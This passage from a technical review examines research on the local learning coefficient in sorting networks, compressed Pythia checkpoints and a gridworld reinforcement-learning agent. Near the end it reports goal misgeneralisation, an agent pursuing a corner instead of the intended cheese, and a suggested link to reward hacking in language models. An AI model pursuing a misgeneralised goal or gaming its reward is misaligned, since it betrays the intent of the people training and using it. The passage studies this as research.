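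With a slope of 1, the scores differ by 3, and softmax gives 12 about 95 per cent of the attention that the two share. If the candidates were 12 and 13, the scores would differ by only 1, and 12 would get about 73 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent would take a slope of 3, so lists with smaller gaps need steeper slopes.

A head could get a steeper slope by making all its weights larger, but weight decay penalizes large weights. It can instead make its regions smaller. If the scores can fall by 6 in total, the slope is 0.5 over a region of 12 numbers and 1 over a region of 6. Because the other head handles the numbers in between, the scores can start high again at the head's next region.

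Starting again can raise the loss, because from a low current number a head may give high scores to both a candidate in a nearby region and one in a distant region. In the standard network, one head copies three ranges of numbers and the other copies two. Steps that jump over one of a head's own ranges make up less than 1 per cent of the training data, but their average loss is between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 on ordinary steps. This higher loss presumably limits how finely a network can divide the vocabulary, since smaller regions would make such jumps more common.

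To test the idea, Urdshals and Urdshals measured the slope in each region of the QK circuits as

slope = average over rows of (leftmost value − rightmost value) / (distance between them)

They combined the regions according to how often the training data used them, and divided by the average size of the QK weights, so that a network could not score higher just by having larger weights. The result is the mean gradient, ∇. If networks make their slopes just steep enough for the gaps in their data, δ̄ times ∇ should be the same for all of them. The best straight line through the results was

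δ̄ · ∇ = 0.004 · δ̄ + 0.468

which is nearly flat. Among the datasets that led to splitting, the mean gap ranges from 2.3 to 18.3, a factor of eight. Over that range the line rises only from about 0.48 to 0.54, or by 13 per cent. The average size of the regions also grew roughly in proportion to the mean gap.

If region size is proportional to δ̄, the number of regions should be proportional to the vocabulary size divided by δ̄. Urdshals and Urdshals don't do this calculation, but it accounts for both of the results from the summer:

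- For the standard lists, 52/4.7 ≈ 11.
- For the vocabulary of 202, 202/18.3 ≈ 11.
- For lists of 20 numbers, 52/2.5 ≈ 21.

These values are relative, not counts of regions. A larger vocabulary should leave the number of regions unchanged, and lists of 20 should roughly double it, from five to nine or ten. The first two values agree because the average gap in a random list of ℓ different numbers is very close to the vocabulary size divided by ℓ + 1. Dividing the vocabulary size by the gap therefore gives about ℓ + 1, whatever the vocabulary size.

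The match for the large vocabulary is best partway through training. At step 2,420, that network's split looked much like the standard one. Later, one head came to copy numbers across the whole vocabulary. Urdshals and Urdshals think the network had reached a qualitatively different solution. The circuit rank and the loss fell slightly during this change, but the LLC did not.

The flat line is also less independent evidence than it seems. The gradient is the fall in score across a region divided by the region's width. If scores fall by about the same relative amount across every region, a constant product is equivalent to a region size proportional to the gap. The argument also assumes that all gaps equal their mean and that scores fall in a straight line, but neither is exactly true.

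A stronger test would be to steepen or flatten the slopes in a trained network and see whether it then sorts narrower or wider gaps best. Urdshals and Urdshals say they have not done this. The difference of up to one region between random seeds is also fairly large when there are only five.

### Copy-suppression here and in GPT-2

Callum McDougall, who wrote the sorting puzzle, had described copy-suppression in GPT-2 with four colleagues in 2023. If the word "Paris" has already occurred in a text and some heads raise its score as the next word, a head in a later layer attends to the earlier "Paris" and lowers that score. McDougall and colleagues found evidence that this keeps the model from being overconfident. They also found that it contributes to self-repair, in which the rest of a network partly compensates when researchers disable one component.

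Urdshals and Urdshals tested what the suppressing head does in the sorting network by removing one head at a time. They replaced each head's output with its average over the dataset, which removed any information about the particular list. Without the suppressing head, the network sorted as accurately as before, but its loss was slightly higher.

They also calculated the Shannon entropy of the predictions, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one number and high when it is spread out. With two candidates, a split of 99 to 1 per cent has an entropy of about 0.06, and a split of 90 to 10 per cent about 0.33. The entropy rose when they removed the suppressing head, so the head makes this network's predictions more confident. McDougall and colleagues had found that suppression had the opposite effect in GPT-2.

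Urdshals and Urdshals attribute the difference to accuracy. The training loss for one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The sorting network is always right, so any increase in p lowers the loss. A language model that is right 60 per cent of the time in some situation minimises its average loss with a confidence of 60 per cent, because higher confidence would add more loss from the wrong answers than it removed from the right ones. On this view, copy-suppression raises or lowers confidence to match the network's accuracy.

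This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Removing the copying head also raised the entropy, so a rise is not specific to suppression. The rise after removing the suppressing head does count against the idea that this head was holding confidence down, since removing it should then have lowered the entropy.

How the head sharpens the predictions is also not obvious. Both heads attend to much the same numbers, and lowering the correct number's score should reduce the probability the network assigns to it. The explanation might be small differences between the heads' attention, or the off-diagonal entries of the OV circuits, which change the scores of nearby numbers.

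Urdshals and Urdshals treat the summer's run on noisy lists as a separate arrangement because the heads' QK circuits differed in it. They saw something similar with lists of only three numbers. The noisy lists might otherwise have been a good test of the calibration idea, because full confidence is a mistake when the training answers are sometimes wrong.

The two networks also differ in structure, which could matter as much as accuracy. In GPT-2, the suppressing head is in a later layer than the copying heads and receives their output as part of its input, so it can respond to a particular mistake. In the sorting network, both heads are in the same layer, so neither receives the other's output. The GPT-2 mechanism also involves a feed-forward block, which the sorting network does not have.

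Urdshals and Urdshals nevertheless see the resemblance as support for the universality hypothesis, the idea that the same structures recur in networks of different sizes and designs. The support is fairly weak, because the two heads have circuits that look alike but opposite effects on confidence.

### Simplification without weight decay

In the abstract, Urdshals and Urdshals report that splitting occurs with or without weight decay, and they take this as support for the broader thesis that neural networks "naturally prefer simpler solutions".

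The loss could also explain the splitting. In the network without weight decay, the loss kept falling while the heads split the vocabulary, and it ended lower than in any of the paper's other networks. The split solution was therefore more accurate as well as simpler, so ordinary training would have moved towards it even without a preference for simplicity. Isolating that preference would require two solutions with the same loss but different LLCs. The one-head network is a further complication, since its LLC fell slightly without any splitting.

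The training algorithm, Adam, could also explain the tendency, because it exerts some pressure towards simplicity itself, as Micurie and Urdshals had noted. The experiment therefore cannot show that the tendency belongs to neural networks in general rather than to this way of training them. Repeating the run with other algorithms and batch sizes would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Simplicity and generality do not always go together in Urdshals and Urdshals's results, although their conclusion describes the tendency as one towards "simpler and more general solutions". The copy-suppressing network had a lower LLC than the standard network but did considerably worse on the kind of list it had not trained on. The network without weight decay had noisier circuits, yet its loss was only about 0.01 on narrow-gap lists, which it had never trained on.

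## Later work on compression and reinforcement learning

Urdshals later joined Timaeus, where Hoogland is executive director and Murfet is director of research, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Two Timaeus papers with Urdshals among the lead authors apply the LLC well beyond sorting. Murfet co-wrote both, and Hoogland co-wrote one. Neither paper cites the fellowship as its origin, so their only connection to it is the shared researchers and the use of the LLC.

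In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) explained why the LLC might matter for AI safety. Two models can reach the same loss in different ways and then behave differently once deployed, so loss alone is not enough to tell them apart. Nobody has a complete account of the circuits in a large language model, so checking the LLC there requires a different method from the one used with the sorting network.

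### Description length and the LLC

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, October 2025) used compression to check how much of a network's capacity a solution depends on. If the solution depends on only a small part, the network should tolerate a lot of compression before its loss rises. Urdshals implemented, ran and analysed all the compression experiments, Edmund Lau developed the theory, and Murfet led the project. Yevgeny Liokumovich gave a talk on a similar subject for PIBBSS in 2024, but the paper neither cites nor thanks Liokumovich.

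The theory is about a message in two parts. A sender wants to transmit n data points to a receiver who has the same network design but not the trained parameters. The sender first transmits a description of a trained network, and then the data, in a code with short messages for whatever that network considers likely. A sender and receiver who both knew the true distribution of the data could skip the description. The redundancy is the extra length of the two-part message compared with that ideal. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code with redundancy

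R = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity.

The first term comes from the volume law. If the settings within tolerance ε fill a thousandth of parameter space, specifying them takes about ten bits. In general, the length is about λ log(1/ε). A rougher description is shorter, but it lengthens the data part by about nε. With ε near 1/n, that extra length stays constant as n grows, and a finer description would add more length than it removed. Setting ε to 1/n gives a first term of λ log n.

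For a million data points, log n is about 20 bits. The disc from the earlier examples has λ = 1 and needs 20 bits, and the strip has λ = 1/2 and needs 10. The loss w₁²·w₂² also has λ = 1/2, but its multiplicity is 2, so the second term reduces the total by nearly 4 bits. In the classical theory, every solution of a model with d parameters needs (d/2) log n bits, whether the solution is simple or complex.

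The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the model can represent their distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, and suggest treating each full window of text as a single data point. The theorem establishes only that such a code exists, and a practical compression method might not compress nearly as well.

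For practical compression they give a less formal argument about quantisation, which rounds every parameter to the nearest point on a grid. With spacing h and d parameters, each cell of the grid has a volume of about hᵈ. If this volume must not exceed that of the region within tolerance, then hᵈ ≤ ε^λ, and the number of bits per parameter is about

bits = (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

Within one model d is fixed, so the number of bits should grow in proportion to λ.

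However, a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the region. For each halving of the error, the formula gives a quarter of a bit per parameter for the strip and half a bit for the disc. But a grid with equal spacing in both directions must be as fine for the strip as for the disc to keep w₁ accurate, and the bits it uses for w₂ are wasted. To average a quarter of a bit, a scheme would have to give w₁ half a bit and w₂ none. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the volume condition is a stand-in for fitting the cell inside the region.

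### The test on Pythia

Pythia is a family of public language models, all trained on the same text in the same order, with checkpoints saved throughout training. Urdshals and colleagues used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they cut off extreme weights, rounded the rest to evenly spaced values, and chose the cut-off that kept the loss lowest. They looked for the smallest number of intervals at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5. A rise of 0.5 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens falls by about 40 per cent.

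Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more intervals. Linear fits over selected ranges of checkpoints had an R² of at least 0.98, and other loss tolerances gave similar curves.

The high R² is less impressive because the fits excluded some checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable. They also dropped step 90,000 for the models with 14 million and 70 million parameters, where their quantisation algorithm failed, and left some of the remaining points out of the fits.

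Training time is a more serious problem. In most of the models, the LLC and the number of intervals both rise smoothly with training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of intervals against the training step or against the LLC gives much the same curves. Any other quantity that grew steadily during training could therefore fit about as well as the LLC. A better test would compare networks of the same size, trained for the same number of steps, that differ in their LLC.

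The fits also don't confirm the formula. The estimated LLCs are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. With an LLC of 300, a billion parameters and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 0.0000003 bits per parameter, and the differences between checkpoints would be far too small to detect. Urdshals and colleagues also describe the number of intervals as growing linearly with the LLC, but in the formula the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, grows linearly. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that checkpoints with higher estimated LLCs are harder to compress.

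Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave weaker results:

- Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly worked less well at higher LLCs, as expected, but in the largest model the relationship flattened late in training.
- Adding noise in proportion to each weight largely gave the expected pattern. Adding noise of the same absolute size to every weight did not, probably because the weights themselves change in size during training.
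- Removing attention heads at random gave curves too uneven to compare with the LLC.

### How reliable the estimates are

Urdshals and colleagues see the compression results as an independent check on LLC estimates in large models, but they list serious problems with those estimates. Real networks do not meet all the conditions under which the sampler is proven to work. The estimates depend on the inverse temperature β, and the only theoretically justified value, 1/log n, is too small for stable estimates in these models. They regard LLCs in the hundreds as unrealistic for networks of this size. They use the same estimation settings throughout each model's training, hypothesizing that any distortion then affects all checkpoints alike.

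Computing time is part of the difficulty. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on an H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, even with chains of only 100 steps, compared with 60,000 for the sorting network.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun examined the estimator in Pythia-1B, one of the models in the compression paper. With the standard pull towards the trained parameters, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. The estimate therefore described a wide area around the trained network, including networks that behave differently. When they made the pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the pull, not the loss.

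Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their own samples to settings that preserve the predictions. They then asked much the same question as the sorting project, whether the geometry changes when the mechanism does, but in a real language model. They studied the task of closing nested brackets, for which they had identified a five-stage circuit by intervening on the network. They measured all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks at 154 checkpoints.

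Changes in how steeply the loss rises around a component, measured by the trace of its Fisher information, tracked changes in how much the component mattered to the prediction, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of the directions that the data constrain, which is closer to the LLC, followed changes across components in general, but not the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. The link between geometry and mechanism therefore exists at this scale, but is looser than the sorting network might suggest.

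The usual LLC estimate has a different weakness when a network is still training. It subtracts the loss at the current parameters as if they were at a local minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works through the case of a linear loss. The sampler drifts downhill, so the average loss falls below its starting value and the estimated LLC is negative.

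Cai's alternative uses the variance of the loss during sampling, which does not depend on a reference value. It then subtracts the noise from measuring the loss on small batches. In small image classifiers at one mid-training checkpoint, that noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance. The corrected variance dipped and then rose in all five networks, a pattern the noise had hidden.

This is a reason for caution about every LLC curve in the sorting project, but it probably does not explain the late fall. A slope lowers the usual estimate, and slopes generally become gentler as training settles, so this effect alone would make the estimated LLC rise late in training.

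The best remedy would be more networks whose LLC is known exactly. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) gives exact LLC values and lists comparing the sampling estimator's results with them as future work.

### From loss to regret

The other Timaeus paper, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by acting and receiving rewards instead of by predicting correct answers. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues published it in January 2026 and revised it on 10 November. Chris Elliott, Urdshals and David Quarel are equal first authors, and the paper does not credit any particular part to Urdshals.

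A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The regret of a policy is the difference between the best achievable average return and the policy's own:

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

In the experiment, an agent that reaches its goal after T steps receives a reward of γ^(T−1), where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.98, reaching the goal in 10 steps gives a reward of about 0.83, and reaching it in 20 gives about 0.68. If the shortest route was 10 steps, an agent that took 20 has a regret of about 0.15 for that episode.

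Ordinary Bayesian learning updates belief by how probable each parameter setting makes the data. Rewards do not provide such a probability, so Elliott and colleagues borrow a principle from control theory that treats e^(−cost) as one. With regret as the cost, the belief in a setting w after n episodes is proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−n · Gₙ(w))

where φ(w) is the initial belief and Gₙ(w) is the regret of w as estimated from the episodes. They call this the generalised posterior.

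Earlier versions of the agent produced the episodes, so their average regret would not equal the regret of w. Elliott and colleagues therefore weight each episode by its probability under w divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. An episode counts double, for example, if the old policy had a 1 per cent chance of making its moves and w has a 2 per cent chance.

They prove that the LLC plays the same role here as in the earlier theory. The free energy near a policy is approximately n times its regret plus λ log n, where λ now describes the volume of parameter settings with nearly the same regret. Belief switches from a simple policy with high regret to a complex one with low regret at the number of episodes n* for which

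n* / log n* = (difference in LLC) / (difference in regret)

The proof requires that no episode can return more than the highest average return achievable from its starting position. This holds when the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy. The requirement fails for a lottery, where a winning ticket pays more than any strategy does on average. For policies that are only locally optimal, the result needs a further condition on variance that has to be checked case by case. This condition matters because the theory uses such policies to explain the early stages of training.

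### A mouse, some cheese and two staircases

In the test environment, the network controls a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid that also contains a piece of cheese. In a proportion α of episodes the cheese can be anywhere, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly. They trained a network with 15 convolutional layers using a standard policy-gradient method, which makes actions more probable when high rewards follow them.

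In most runs, the policy stayed nearly constant for long periods and then changed quickly. The table shows the LLC in each phase for 25 networks with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

| What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Goes to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

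At each transition the regret dropped and the LLC jumped, which Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". They chose these values of α and γ because two transitions occurred most often with them, and 23 of the 25 networks went through all three phases. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the networks skipped the corner phase.

A statistical test on the 23 networks rejected a straight-line relationship between the LLC and the regret (p ≈ 0.0001), which suggests that the LLC was not simply the regret in other units. Stronger evidence comes from estimates that used only episodes with the cheese in the corner. Going to the corner and going to the cheese both have zero regret in those episodes, yet the LLC often spiked or changed direction when the network switched from one to the other. These estimates were much noisier, but they are the paper's closest match to Hoogland's case of two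 models with the same loss and different behaviour.

The theory predicts the order of the phases better than their timing. The LLCs of the random and corner policies differ by about 98. If their regrets differed by 0.05, for example, the formula would predict a switch after about 19,000 episodes, or two training steps with the experiment's 9,600 parallel environments. Networks with these settings took about 990 steps, according to the paper's fitted formula. Elliott and colleagues claim only a qualitative match and say that the relation between their posterior and gradient training is an open problem.

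According to the fitted formula, the networks also leave the random policy later when α is higher. Elliott and colleagues had argued that a higher α increases the incentive to leave it, so a stronger incentive evidently does not always lead to an earlier transition.

Estimating the LLC is harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. Regret has a maximum, so a sampler that moves too far from the checkpoint reaches generic bad policies, which all have nearly the same regret and provide little information. If the pull back toward the checkpoint is too weak, the sampler may instead start to train the network, depending on other settings. Elliott and colleagues used five chains of 6,000 steps, which took about five GPU-hours per checkpoint.

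They connect the result to AI alignment through goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. If they had stopped their example run at step 2,000, the mouse would have headed for the corner instead of the cheese. They argue that a simpler policy with higher regret can be the better choice for the amount of data seen so far, so this behaviour need not be a failure of optimisation. They suggest that the same could apply to reward hacking in language models, but the gridworld experiment does not test that.

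### Why the LLC rises in one case and falls in the other

In the gridworld, the LLC rises as performance improves. In the standard sorting network, it also rose at first, while the loss fell steeply, but it fell along with the loss when the heads split the vocabulary. Elliott and colleagues do not cite the sorting paper or discuss this difference. The compression paper cites the sorting paper as evidence that changes in the LLC accompany new algorithmic abilities, but it does not discuss the direction of the change either.

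The sorting result is consistent with the theory, because Elliott and colleagues describe falling regret with rising LLC as the most typical transition, not the only one. But the theory does not explain the result well. A solution with lower loss and lower LLC has lower free energy for any dataset of more than one point, so a Bayesian learner would have no reason to prefer the overlapping heads first. If the estimates are right, the model must learn the overlapping heads first because of how gradient training moves through parameter space, which the theory leaves out.

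The LLC also fell late in training in the gridworld. In every run, it declined gradually after the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, while the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the network finding simpler representations of the same policy. This fits the theory better than the sorting result does, since the solution with the lower LLC should be favored when performance is equal.

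The estimator might also contribute to this decline. The overall size of the weights grew throughout training, from about 70 to 77, while the strength of the pull towards the trained parameters stayed fixed. That pull limits how far the sampler moves, and the same distance is a smaller relative change when the weights are larger. This could lower the estimate even if the solution had not become simpler. Repeating the estimates with a pull adjusted to the size of the weights would help separate the two explanations.
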